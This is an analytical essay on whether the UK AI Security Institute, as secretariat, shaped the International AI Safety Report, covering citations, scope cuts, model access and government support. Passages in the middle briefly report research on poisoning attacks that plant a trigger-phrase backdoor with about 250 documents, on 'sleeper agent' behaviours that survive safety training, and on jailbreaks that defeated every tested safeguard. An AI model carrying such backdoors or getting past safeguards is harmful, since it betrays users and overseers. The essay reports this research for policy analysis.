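Hackenburg was one of dozens of reviewers, and reviewers had much less influence than the people who decided the Report's content. Still, the two acknowledgements show that the institute's research and the Report were less separate than the contributor lists alone suggest.

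### What the people involved have said

Most of the public testimony comes from Bengio. His 2025 foreword contains the promise of independence and his thanks to the British government for "outstanding operational support". He is the best-placed witness because he chaired the panel and made the final decisions, and he would know if an official had told him to change a finding.

The chair isn't a neutral witness, since British ministers appointed him, he advises the institute, and his own reputation depends on the Report being independent. His word is good evidence that nobody gave him orders, but weaker evidence that the secretariat's advice didn't influence him. Even an entirely honest chair who is busy and meets the secretariat regularly may find it hard to say afterwards which of his decisions would have been different without those meetings.

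Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish panel member, did not blame the secretariat in his dissent from the interim report. His case slightly favours the independence account, because his dissent criticised the whole report and still reached readers through the procedure that the secretariat helps to run.

The institute has at least once described its role in grander terms than the usual "operational support". In the May 2024 progress report, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, presented the interim report as "Product 3", after the institute's safety tests and Inspect, its open-source software for testing models. He credited Bengio as the interim report's chair and said only that the institute provided the secretariat. New public bodies like to claim achievements, so the word "product" is weak evidence that the institute controlled the Report. It does suggest that the institute's leaders thought of the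 Report as partly theirs.

No member of the secretariat appears to have published their recollections of the work, and no writer seems to have described in detail what the secretariat did to a draft. Direct criticism of Britain's hosting of the secretariat is also hard to find. Critics have mostly objected to the Report's focus on frontier risks, which is a complaint about Bengio's choice of scope unless they can show that the host influenced that choice.

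The silence is hard to interpret. There may have been nothing to report, but people who benefit from a process, and who may want to be invited to the next one, don't often criticise it in public.

### What would count against each account

Holders of both accounts can agree that the institute supplied no writers and that Bengio could reject its advice. They still disagree, partly over what "influence" means. Bauer et al. (2024) quote a definition from the 2009 framework chapter, in which a bureaucracy's influence is the sum of the effects "observable for, and attributable to" it, but depart from it because they want to study the potential for influence. Nobody has yet shown that the secretariat influenced the Report's content in the 2009 sense, but it has quite a lot of potential for influence because it has access to the Chair and sits between the panel and the writers.

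The other part of the disagreement is about facts, namely how often the secretariat's advice changes Bengio's mind and whose side the institute's staff take when his wishes and the institute's interests differ. Ege et al. (2021) define bureaucratic influence on the content of decisions by comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Here that means asking how the Report would have differed if, say, the OECD had run the secretariat with the same chair and writers. Nobody can rerun the process, but some observations would still help answer the question.

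The independence account would be in trouble if any of these came to light:

- drafts in which a finding changed on the secretariat's advice against the judgement of the people who had written it
- panel comments that never reached the writers, or reached them in a form the members did not recognise
- a request from a British minister or official that the secretariat passed on as its own advice

A single example would embarrass the government but settle little, because editors often improve texts over their authors' objections and Bengio is free to take good advice from anyone. A series of changes that all suited British policy would be far more serious.

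The process account would be weaker if the Report published its review comments with the writers' replies, as the IPCC does, and these showed that comments arrived intact and were answered on their merits. It would also be weaker if it emerged that the secretariat had pressed for something important to the institute and Bengio had refused. A change of host would be another good test. If the next edition read much the same, it probably hadn't mattered very much who ran the secretariat, although the field changes so quickly that a new edition will differ anyway.

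Each side can also protect its view from evidence. Jörgens and colleagues report that secretariats tend to hide their preferences or present them as someone else's, which is partly why clear examples of their influence are relatively scarce. That is a fair warning to researchers, but a critic who treats the lack of evidence as a sign of skilful concealment cannot be proved wrong. A defender can likewise call every accepted suggestion a free choice by the writers, because Bengio always has the formal power to refuse, and then no evidence of influence could count.

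The secretariat and the Chair hold most of the decisive documents. Because the institute is part of a government department, people can request its records under British freedom of information law, although the exemptions for international relations and policy advice could cover much of this material. The published text is easier to access. If the institute's position affected the content, one plausible sign is whose research the writers relied on, and anyone can count the references listed in each full edition.

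## How much of the report's evidence comes from the institute

If the institute had used its position to promote its own work, that work should appear unusually often among the Report's references. In the 2026 edition, the reference list starts on page 157 and is numbered in order of first citation. The first 635 references cover the chapter on capabilities, the sections on malicious use and the start of the section on reliability. They would make up 44 per cent of the list if it has 1,451 references, an unconfirmed total from an outside summary.

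### A count of the references

The table compares the institute with two other evaluators and two developers. METR is a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, and Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI trends. A reference counts if it names the organisation as its author, publisher or website.

| Organisation | References among the first 635 | Share | First cited in the section on cyberattacks |
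|---|---|---|---|
| The institute | 4 | 0.6% | 3 |
| METR | 7 | 1.1% | 1 |
| Epoch AI | 21 | 3.3% | 0 |
| OpenAI | 22 | 3.5% | 3 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 2.4% | 5 |

The institute comes last, and only one of its four publications, an update from May 2024, mainly reports results from testing models. The others describe its approach to evaluations, a protocol for getting the best performance out of a model during a test, and ways to manage the risks of open-weight models.

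The rule misses papers that institute staff published elsewhere. At least four of the 635 are such papers, which brings the institute's total to eight, or 1.3 per cent. The true number could be higher, because the list gives no affiliations and leaves out the middle of any author list with more than 18 names. Counting by author would raise other organisations' totals too. For instance, METR's researchers wrote RE-Bench, a well-known test of AI research skills, but its entry doesn't mention METR. The institute's total of eight is therefore not comparable with METR's seven.

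The numbers are also a little rough because some works appear twice. The list includes one paper on AI and hacking under two titles, and a paper on whether AI developers will run out of training data as both a preprint and a conference paper.

The bigger limitation is that the 635 references leave out those that first appear in the sections on loss of control, safeguards and open-weight models, which come later in the list. The institute does a lot of research on those subjects, so its share there may well be higher. The count also doesn't cover the interim report or the 2025 edition, which have their own lists. Few institute results were probably available for the interim report, since it came out in the same month as the May 2024 update.

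The British government as a whole also supplied few of the references. Apart from the previous edition of the Report, six of the 635 come from British government bodies, four of them from the institute. At least eight come from American government bodies, such as the FBI and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

### Three claims and the studies behind them

Counting references gives each one equal weight, but one study can support a headline finding while twenty others support details. At the front of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list seven key developments since the previous edition, and they don't credit the institute for any of them. On cyberattacks, they write that "security analyses by AI companies" show criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools. On biological weapons, they point to companies that added safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that a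 model would help novices.

For its May 2024 update, the institute tested the cyber capabilities of five unnamed models. Several could solve hacking exercises set for school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. These results were useful at the time but old by February 2026. The report seems to cite the update mainly for its methods, because the surrounding references are about problems with testing, such as models having seen the test questions during training.

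The section on cyberattacks has plenty of other evidence. It introduces about 86 references, including academic tests such as Cybench and CyberGym, the results of a DARPA competition to find and fix software flaws, and threat reports from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Without the institute's update, the main findings would probably have been the same.

The institute contributed more to the evidence on persuasion, through *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the institute and several universities. They had nearly 77,000 people talk with AI models about political issues, covering 19 models and 707 issues, and measured how far the conversations changed people's views. Extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual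 mattered less. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

In their summary, Bengio and colleagues write that in experiments AI-generated content "can be as effective as human-written content". That claim doesn't depend on Hackenburg's paper, which mostly compares AI models with each other. Studies that compare AI with people support it more directly, such as one in *Nature Communications* on policy messages and another that offered human persuaders money for succeeding. The section cites more than a dozen other studies of AI persuasion, nearly all from universities.

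Hackenburg is more prominent in this section than the institute. He is the first author of four references, only one of which was an institute publication, and the Report also thanks him as an informal reviewer. Helen Margetts of Oxford, a senior adviser to the Report, co-wrote three of the four. Specialist reviewers have often written some of the best papers on their subject, but Hackenburg was still unlikely to be neutral about whether the Report should cite his.

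In a third example, researchers from the institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied attacks that plant documents in a model's training data so that a certain phrase triggers bad behaviour. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the larger models trained on more text. In their test the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could plant more dangerous behaviour as easily.

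The Report cites the poisoning paper alongside about ten others on attacks against AI systems, including Anthropic's "sleeper agents" study, which found that hidden behaviours could survive safety training. The poisoning paper adds a specific and surprising result, and is probably the clearest case of the institute giving the Report something it could not have found elsewhere.

### Writers who have published with the institute

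Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, who co-wrote the poisoning paper, also wrote for the Report's 2026 edition. Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wrote for the same edition, worked with Geoffrey Irving of the AI Security Institute on a paper about removing dangerous biology from training data. Bengio and several AI Security Institute researchers co-wrote, with many others, a paper on monitoring AI models by reading their written reasoning.

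The Report's writers can cite the institute's research without the secretariat recommending it. A writer who has spent months on a paper with institute staff knows their research and probably trusts it. This would be true wherever the secretariat was based. The field is small, and these writers also have co-authors at many other organisations.

Readers cannot easily see these ties. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk next to every reference that an AI company published or that mostly company employees wrote. This is good practice, and they could easily add a second symbol for work by the institute or by the Report's own writers, which has no mark of its own. The paper on written reasoning has an asterisk because of its company authors, but the persuasion and poisoning papers have no mark to show that the institute helped produce them.

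### The institute's own report on AI trends

The institute published its own report on much the same subject less than seven weeks before the 2026 edition appeared. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), dated 18 December, describes the Frontier AI Trends Report as the institute's first public overview of how the most advanced models are changing. The report is based on two years of the institute's tests.

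The two are easy to confuse, since staff at the same institute work on both and neither makes policy recommendations. Their authorship and purpose are quite different:

| | International AI Safety Report | Frontier AI Trends Report |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Independent researchers under Bengio | The institute |
| Evidence | Published research from many sources | The institute's own tests |
| International review | Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations | None mentioned in the factsheet |
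| Purpose | A shared scientific basis for many governments | Public understanding, and evidence for British policy and work with developers |

The AI Security Institute states in the factsheet that one aim is to "highlight the world-leading technical work" of its own staff. This aim is normal for a public body but would be out of place in the International Report.

The results are more specific than most of what the institute had published before. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models succeeded at under 9 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about 50 per cent in 2025. A model first completed an expert-level task in 2025. The length of some cyber tasks models could do unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

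The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology also reported that safeguards had improved. The institute's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

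These results would have been highly relevant to the International Report's section on cyberattacks, but that section contains the institute's results from May 2024 and doesn't cite the much newer ones in the Trends Report. Any source cited in that section would be among the first 635 references, and the Trends Report isn't. A later chapter could still cite it.

The most likely reason is timing, since the writers must have been nearly finished by 18 December. But they were still adding some references, including a paper that the Chinese company DeepSeek released that month. They also cite an OECD study dated 2026, which they had presumably seen before it came out. The secretariat could have arranged something similar for the Trends Report, which was written in the same organisation, but it either didn't try or didn't succeed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the host used the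 Report to advertise its research.

The factsheet shows no sign of borrowing from the International Report either. It doesn't mention the report, and the institute had its own data. The two also use different measures for software tasks. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably complete" some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. The institute found that models completed hour-long tasks more than 40 per cent of the time. Both statements can be true, because a model that often fails at hour-long tasks may still be reliable at shorter ones.

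The government says that the Trends Report will become a regular publication. There should therefore be more institute results to cite in later editions of the International Report, and an increase in citations of the institute's work in the next edition would not by itself be evidence of favouritism.

### The institute's access to models

The institute's tests are valuable largely because it can examine models before the public can. It says it has "priority access to top models" (AI Security Institute). In an account of its work on safeguards, it also says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it tools and details of their safeguards that were not public. University researchers rarely get anything similar.

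This access depends on voluntary agreements with the companies, and it became less secure in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, a director of the institute, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had received the model.

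Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their new models until American officials had tested them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, a senior American official defended this as standard policy for new frontier models from American companies. The institute still had some access, since it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release.

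On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the American government had changed its mind and developers could again share models with the institute before release (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him crediting weeks of talks with the American government and the companies.

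The newsletter thezvi's line that month, "UK AISI regains access", refers to this. The access was to unreleased AI models and was unrelated to the International Report or its secretariat. "Regains" is slightly too strong, since *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, reports that ministers never confirmed the institute had lost access more widely. When a reporter asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he answered that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

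None of this affected the 2026 edition, which was already out, but it could affect later ones. If the institute loses access, the writers will have fewer independent results to check against what companies say about their own models. A body that needs the companies' goodwill may also hesitate to publish results that embarrass them, although there is no evidence that this has happened.

### Favour or scarcity

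The institute's share of the evidence is low in the chapters counted, although there were two good reasons to expect it to be high. First, the secretariat could have steered writers towards its colleagues' research. Second, few organisations test models before release. The institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, so even writers with no connection to it would want its results.

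The institute had chances to promote its work, since staff who comment on a draft can suggest their own papers. In the interim report, published by the UK government, the secretariat thanked the institute and four other British organisations for "support, comments, and feedback". If staff suggested their own papers for the 2026 edition, this led to few citations in these chapters.

Epoch AI has five times as many references as the institute, and one of its researchers, Anson Ho, was among the 2026 edition's writers. He may have favoured sources he knew well, but Epoch also publishes figures on chips, data centres and training costs that few others collect and that the capabilities chapter needs. The count can't distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that having a researcher among the writers could matter more for an organisation's citations than running the secretariat.

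Secrecy probably explains much of the institute's low share. In January 2026, an MP asked which companies had given the institute their newest models before release. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament). The institute briefs ministers and reports weaknesses to the companies, and much of that work never produces a document the writers could cite.

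Early access is also less useful for an annual report than for advising a minister. The institute may know what a model can do weeks before anyone else, but once the model is public, METR and the universities can test it too. By the time a new edition appears, the writers can often choose between several studies. The institute's advantage lasts longer for tests that need either the companies' private tools or models with their safeguards switched off.

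Some of the institute's findings may reach the Report through companies' "system cards", which describe the tests a company ran on a new model and sometimes include results from the institute. The Report cites many of these cards, and a count by publisher credits each one to the company. The institute's contribution may therefore be somewhat larger than four references in 635, but measuring the difference would require reading each card.

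## Whether the 2025 rename changed what the report covers

The references show little sign that the institute used the Report to promote its own research. It may have had more effect on which subjects the Report covers. The institute changed its name and priorities in February 2025, the same month Bengio's team began planning the second edition. That edition's list of risks is noticeably different from the first's.

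| Type of risk | Sections in January 2025 | Sections in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
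| | Bias | No section |
| | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| | Global AI R&D divide | No section |
| | Market concentration and single points of failure | No section |
| | Risks to the environment | No section |
| | Risks to privacy | No section |
| | Risks of copyright infringement | No section |
| | No section | Risks to human autonomy |

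Six of the 13 subjects lost their sections, and a new section on human autonomy brought the total to eight. It covers people relying on AI to think and decide for them, or becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. There, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which doctors were about 6 per cent worse at finding tumours without AI after several months of working with it.

The part on risk management also now includes the discussion of open-weight models, which had been at the end of the risk chapter, and a new section on societal resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm that AI causes. The new contents list has no counterpart to the 2025 edition's separate section on technical methods for privacy.

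The six dropped sections filled about 38 of the 96 pages in the 2025 risk chapter. The environment section was the longest in that chapter, at about 11 pages. The 2026 chapter has 52 pages, and nearly all of the difference comes from dropping those six sections and moving the open-weight section. Malicious use gets 26 pages in both editions, so its share of the chapter rose from about a quarter to a half.

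### What is left of the six subjects

All six subjects still come up in the 2026 edition, but mostly in passing.

The report still covers bias, but mainly as a limit on what AI can do. In the section on current capabilities, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday American culture but only 12 per cent of those about Ethiopian culture. Models also tend to leave out poorer areas when they recommend places such as restaurants. The part on risk management also mentions discrimination, because Nvidia and Cohere cover it in their safety policies. The report shows that AI works worse for some people than for others, but no section is about what happens when a biased model helps decide who gets a job or a loan.

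The report now covers the research divide in a chart and some paragraphs on inequality. The chart shows that American developers made 64.5 per cent of the "notable" models of 2024 and Chinese developers 24.2 per cent. The section on labour markets includes an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in rich countries as in poor ones.

The writers kept half of the section on market concentration and single points of failure. In the part on risk management, they warn that hospitals, banks and schools increasingly depend on the same few models, so one flaw could cause trouble in all of them at once. They say much less about the market power of the companies that own the models. In his foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists "concentration of power" among the challenges that the edition reviews, although it has no section on the subject.

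The environment received worse coverage. The writers discuss electricity at some length, but as a resource AI developers might run out of. They cite projections that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and conclude that a power shortage will probably not stop developers from training larger models before the end of the decade. This is useful for forecasting AI progress, but it doesn't give ministers an estimate of the power stations' emissions.

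The report mentions privacy and copyright in scattered remarks. One of its examples of AI agent failure is an agent that sent a user's private image to an outside tool. It raises copyright because companies that keep their training data secret may be hiding their use of protected works.

### The reasons given for the narrower scope

In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio says that the Report now focuses on emerging risks, "following extensive consultation". His reasons are that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other efforts, including the UN Scientific Panel. He presents the narrower focus as one of two changes that make the Report more useful and accessible, along with the addition of forecasts and scenarios.

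In the introduction, Bengio and colleagues tie the first reason to the evidence dilemma. They think a synthesis can help most where scientists understand least, because the dilemma is worst there. They also appeal to the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments stressed the particular risks of frontier AI while recognising wider concerns such as fairness and privacy. On this view, the 2026 edition returned to what governments had originally asked for. According to a footnote, the 2025 edition also covered "issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The footnote doesn't list the research divide or market concentration.

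These are sensible reasons, but they don't fully explain which subjects stayed. The writers define emerging risks as those that arise "at the frontier of AI capabilities". Loss of control and biological weapons clearly fit. Deepfake pornography fits less well, since the writers note that many of the tools are free or cheap and require no technical skill. Chatbot companions don't obviously need the most advanced models either. Yet the electricity demand of the largest training runs, which is very close to the frontier, no longer has its own section. The definition is loose enough that someone had to decide which subjects to include, and the rules give that decision to Bengio.

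The second reason had a practical problem, because the UN Scientific Panel didn't publish even a preliminary report until July 2026, five months after the Report had left the wider subjects to others. Governments that had relied on the Report for a summary of research on bias or privacy had to wait or use the 2025 edition.

Details of the consultation might show who wanted the change, but the edition gives few. Bengio does not say in the foreword whom he consulted, what he asked or how many people preferred a narrower report. The edition's summary of its process describes the review of drafts, which comes after the choice of scope. Bengio presumably consulted the Expert Advisory Panel, as he had for the interim report. If so, the secretariat probably organised at least part of the consultation, since its duties include convening the panel.

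### Whether the scope followed the institute

The timing is consistent with the suspicion that the rename changed what the report covers. In the same month that planning for the 2026 edition began, the British government ruled out a focus on bias for the institute. The report's secretariat worked inside the institute, and the 2026 edition has no section on bias.

Some other changes also match the institute's new priorities. The section on fake content now has "criminal activity" in its title and deals with fraud, extortion and child sexual abuse material, and fraud and child sexual abuse were among those priorities. The new section on societal resilience covers a subject the institute researches. Bengio and colleagues mention there that the institute gave grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for projects to protect societal systems.

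The writers changed as well. Only 13 of the 28 members of the 2025 writing group wrote for the next edition. Those who did not include Emma Strubell, known for measuring the energy that language models use, Deborah Raji, who has studied bias in facial recognition, and the privacy researcher Florian Tramèr. The secretariat advises Bengio on the group's membership, so a critic could suspect that it influenced these changes. But a team that has decided to drop the environment as a topic has less need of an expert on it, and some of the writers may have been busy.

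Most of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Planning for a second edition would have started in early 2025 anyway, because the first came out at the end of January. All four sections on malicious use got new titles, even where the meaning hardly changed. The resilience section also covers projects by the American defence research agency DARPA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and discusses subjects far from security, such as unemployment insurance and lifelong learning.

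The rename explains only one of the six cuts. The government said that the institute would stop focusing on bias and freedom of speech, but it didn't mention copyright, privacy, the environment or the research divide in the same passage. The new name also didn't require the Report to drop its longest section on any risk. A wish to avoid overlap with other bodies explains all six cuts fairly well, and so does a wish for a shorter report.

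The Report's contents also count against the suspicion that the institute cut it to suit its own priorities. Labour markets would have been an easy subject to remove, but the section stayed. It reports, for example, that employment had fallen among young workers in the American jobs most exposed to AI. The team then added seven pages on human autonomy, with material on critical thinking and loneliness. Neither labour markets nor human autonomy was among the priorities that the government announced with the new name.

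The Chair's own views don't settle whether the rename changed what the report covers. At the launch of the 2026 edition, he said that people pay too little attention to how AI could create monopolies or help politicians keep power, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Yet his report had just lost its section on market concentration. He may have thought that other bodies would cover the topic better or that the research was too thin, or he may have given way to people who wanted a narrower report. All three explanations are compatible with the rule that he decides the scope, and the third would not show that those people were British officials.

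It is more plausible that the rename influenced the report indirectly, through the secretariat's staff. Once the institute no longer focused on bias, they would have met fewer colleagues who worked on it and heard more about cyberattacks and biological weapons. When Bengio asked them which sections policymakers found useful, their answers might have reflected this change without any instruction from a minister. Such influence would be hard to detect, even for the people involved.

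A few documents would help to separate influence from coincidence:

- an outline of the second edition from before 14 February 2025, to show whether Bengio's team already planned to drop bias
- the replies to the consultation, to show whether panel members from other countries asked for the same cuts
- the secretariat's written advice on scope, to show whether it recommended a list of subjects and whether that list resembled the institute's

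If the first outline had no section on bias, the rename could hardly have caused the cut. If other governments mostly wanted to keep the section and the secretariat advised dropping it, the suspicion that the rename played a part would be much stronger. Without records of the outline or that advice, it is only possible to say that the institute's new priorities may have made it easier to drop bias, and that they poorly explain the other five cuts.

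### What carried on after the rename

The rename changed little about how the Report is made. Bengio remained Chair, and the institute and Mila still supplied the secretariat, though many of the institute's listed members were new. The Crown still owned the text, the address for enquiries stayed the same, and in October 2025 the British government still presented the 2024 rules as the procedure.

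The senior advisers hardly changed either. Of the 24 in the 2026 edition, 23 had advised on the previous one. They include people who work on the social effects of AI, such as the sociologist Alondra Nelson and Susan Leavy, who studies gender bias in AI. They could have left if they had thought a security agency had taken over the Report. Their presence doesn't mean they approved of the cuts, because senior advisers comment on drafts but have no vote on the scope.

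Both editions also cover the same basic subject: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how to manage them. Their promises of independence are nearly identical. The 2025 edition states that the experts "collectively" had full discretion over the content, and the 2026 edition uses "jointly" instead.

The Report also kept "Safety" in its title after the institute had dropped the word from its own name. The new emphasis is easier to see in the ministers' forewords. In 2025, Peter Kyle and Clara Chappaz wrote in theirs that "safety brings trust". A year later, Kanishka Narayan titled his "Building a secure future for AI through international cooperation". Ministers write the forewords for themselves, so they are evidence of what the British government wanted to stress, but little evidence of what the scientists wrote.

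### The argument over the Report's focus

People can object to the narrower scope without believing that the institute influenced it. The most common complaint is that focusing on frontier risks draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Ministers have limited time and money, and if the main international review of the research has eight sections on risk and none on bias, they may conclude that bias matters less, even though the review does not state this.

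Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish panel member, made a related complaint in his dissent from the interim report, asking for human rights assessments in future editions. The 2026 cuts went in the opposite direction. They are also hard to reconcile with Vaishnaw's foreword, which says that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. Of the sections cut, the one on the research divide was closest to that concern.

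Bengio and colleagues make a similar criticism of AI companies. They observe that the companies' safety policies concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, and so put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate images. Their own report covers the images better but has no section on surveillance.

Their main reply is that the research on some present harms is fairly solid, so a government that wants to act on them has less need of an international panel to interpret it. They can also point out that the edition still covers many present harms. It cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 per cent said that someone had made non-consensual intimate images of them. It also covers fraud by voice cloning, false medical advice and the loss of work for freelance writers.

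The page counts partly support this reply. The section on loss of control went from about ten pages to eight, and the one on biological and chemical weapons also got a little shorter, so the team didn't use the space it saved to write more about catastrophes. "Crowding out" is the wrong description of what happened inside the Report, because the Report as a whole became shorter. The complaint about a minister's attention is harder to answer, because severe risks now make up a larger share of the Report.

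A reader who thinks the danger of catastrophe is real and near could make the opposite complaint, that the same edition's even-handedness plays the danger down. Loss of control is one section of eight. The writers say in the summary that current systems lack the capabilities to cause it, and in the section they present both experts who find human extinction plausible and experts who dismiss it. The cut-off date adds to the complaint, because the edition covers only evidence from before December 2025 and the field moves quickly.

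Bengio speaks more urgently outside the Report. He told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that people could no longer be "in total denial" about them. He also said that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than the ability to detect and block them. Speaking as a researcher instead of as Chair, he argued that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement, which the Report does not recommend, and compared such an agreement to the management of nuclear risks.

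But a review can't be more certain than the research it covers. Bengio and colleagues call loss of control a risk of uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity, so they take it seriously without giving it a probability. They also include forecasts of very fast progress. In one pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Skilled general forecasters gave 8 per cent. Reporting both figures is more useful to a government than reporting only the higher one.

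A more alarming report would also have been harder to write with people like Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who doubt that catastrophe is likely, and easier for governments that share their doubts to ignore. The drawback is that readers who want to know what Bengio himself expects have to look elsewhere. That seems acceptable for a document meant to represent the research, but only if readers understand that a cautious sentence about a severe risk is not a reassurance.

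## Which governments back and use the report

Thirty countries have nominated a member to the Report's panel, but nobody seems to have shown that any of them changed a decision because of the Report. Its organisers often mention how many governments support it, but that support can take very different forms. Nominating a panel member requires almost nothing of a government. A government can also endorse the Report in a summit text, cite it in a law or policy document, or decide something differently because of it.

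### The panel from 2024 to 2026

When Britain announced the panel in February 2024, the American member was Saif M. Khan, an adviser at the Department of Commerce, and the Chinese member was Yi Zeng. The Independent reported that Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, held the UK's seat. By the January 2025 edition, Chris Johnson of DSIT had replaced her, while Khan and Zeng remained.

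The panel was fairly stable after that. Of the 33 members listed in Bengio's 2025 edition, 27 were still on the UK government's list in July 2025. Kenya, the United Arab Emirates, the OECD and the United States had replaced their members, and Australia and the Philippines had vacancies. The new American member was Abby Warren, a lawyer from the same department as Khan. Donald Trump had become president in January, so his administration apparently chose to fill the seat at first.

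The Key Updates of October and November 2025 both mention 30 countries without naming them. The February 2026 edition lists 29, and the missing one is the United States. The word "including" before the list could leave room for an unnamed country, but Bengio's website also gives the number as 29. The United States therefore probably left in the ten weeks before publication, unless the figure in the Key Updates was already out of date.

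Every country on the panel for the 2025 edition has stayed except the United States. The United States and China develop most of the leading models, but only China now has a nominee on the panel.

### Why the United States is missing

Bengio confirmed at the launch that the American government had not backed the 2026 edition. He said it had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one, and that he would have preferred as wide a consensus as possible. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, and no American official seems to have publicly explained the decision.

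The 2024 rules do not ask governments to "sign" anything, so Bengio probably meant that the Americans did not want to appear on the list of countries. If so, American officials commented on the text before their government withdrew its name. The writers may have adopted some of those comments, but readers cannot tell which.

The decision fits the administration's general attitude to AI safety. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* recalls Vice President JD Vance's argument at the Paris summit in February 2025 that countries would win at AI by building it, not by "hand-wringing about safety". A month later the American standards agency, NIST, told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. In June the Department of Commerce renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)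 and changed its mission.

The administration was also reluctant to join other countries' projects after the Report came out. In June 2026 it opposed working with international governing bodies on AI frameworks, although a senior State Department official said conversations with allies continued (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* 2026). That autumn France proposed a G7 group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. The French digital minister said the United States would not join a statement with the other six countries, and a White House official called the plan vague and expressed concern about bureaucracy (UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative*, relaying Politico Europe).

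A quarrel with the British secretariat is an unlikely explanation, since a French proposal fared no better. But the general attitude doesn't explain the timing. Vance's speech, NIST's instruction and the renaming of the American institute all happened before July 2025, when Warren was still on the panel's list. The Report also sets no standards, so a government that opposes international standards could have stayed. Something in the draft may have put the Americans off, or the question of their name may not have come up until the edition was nearly finished.

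The British institute kept its contacts with Washington after the American name disappeared from the Report. In October 2026, Narayan credited talks held eight months after that disappearance for the institute's access to new models. But CAISI, the institute's closest counterpart, was in a poor state by then. Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported that it had no head in early November.

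America's absence from the panel probably made little difference to the text, because the panel only advises and many Americans worked on the 2026 edition anyway. At least eight of the edition's 24 senior advisers were based at American universities or research institutes, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed drafts. The absence matters more in Washington, because the British government expects panel members to promote the findings in their own countries and nobody in the American government now has that job.

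### What a seat commits a government to

A seat on the panel commits a government to very little. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of "any of the governments that have supported its development". Some panel members, such as the Japanese nominee, did not work for the government that nominated them.

Other descriptions of the Report often suggest stronger government support. In its press release, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report wrote that the panel "backed" the Report. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) went further and called it "backed by 33 governments". That number wrongly includes the UN, the OECD and the EU alongside the 30 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues,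 2026) correctly gives 29 national governments but keeps the word "backed". A reader could easily conclude that 29 governments had approved the findings, when each had only nominated somebody to comment on a draft.

The same point applies to the United States. It didn't withdraw an endorsement of the Report's findings, because a nomination had never been one.

Forewords are a stronger form of support because ministers sign them. Clara Chappaz and Peter Kyle called the 2025 edition "a global reference point and a tool to inform policy on AI safety". In 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that the Report was meant to help countries shape national strategies. Only British, French and Indian ministers have signed forewords to a full edition. France and India had their own reasons to welcome the Report, since each was about to host a summit for which an edition was written.

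### The Report at the summits

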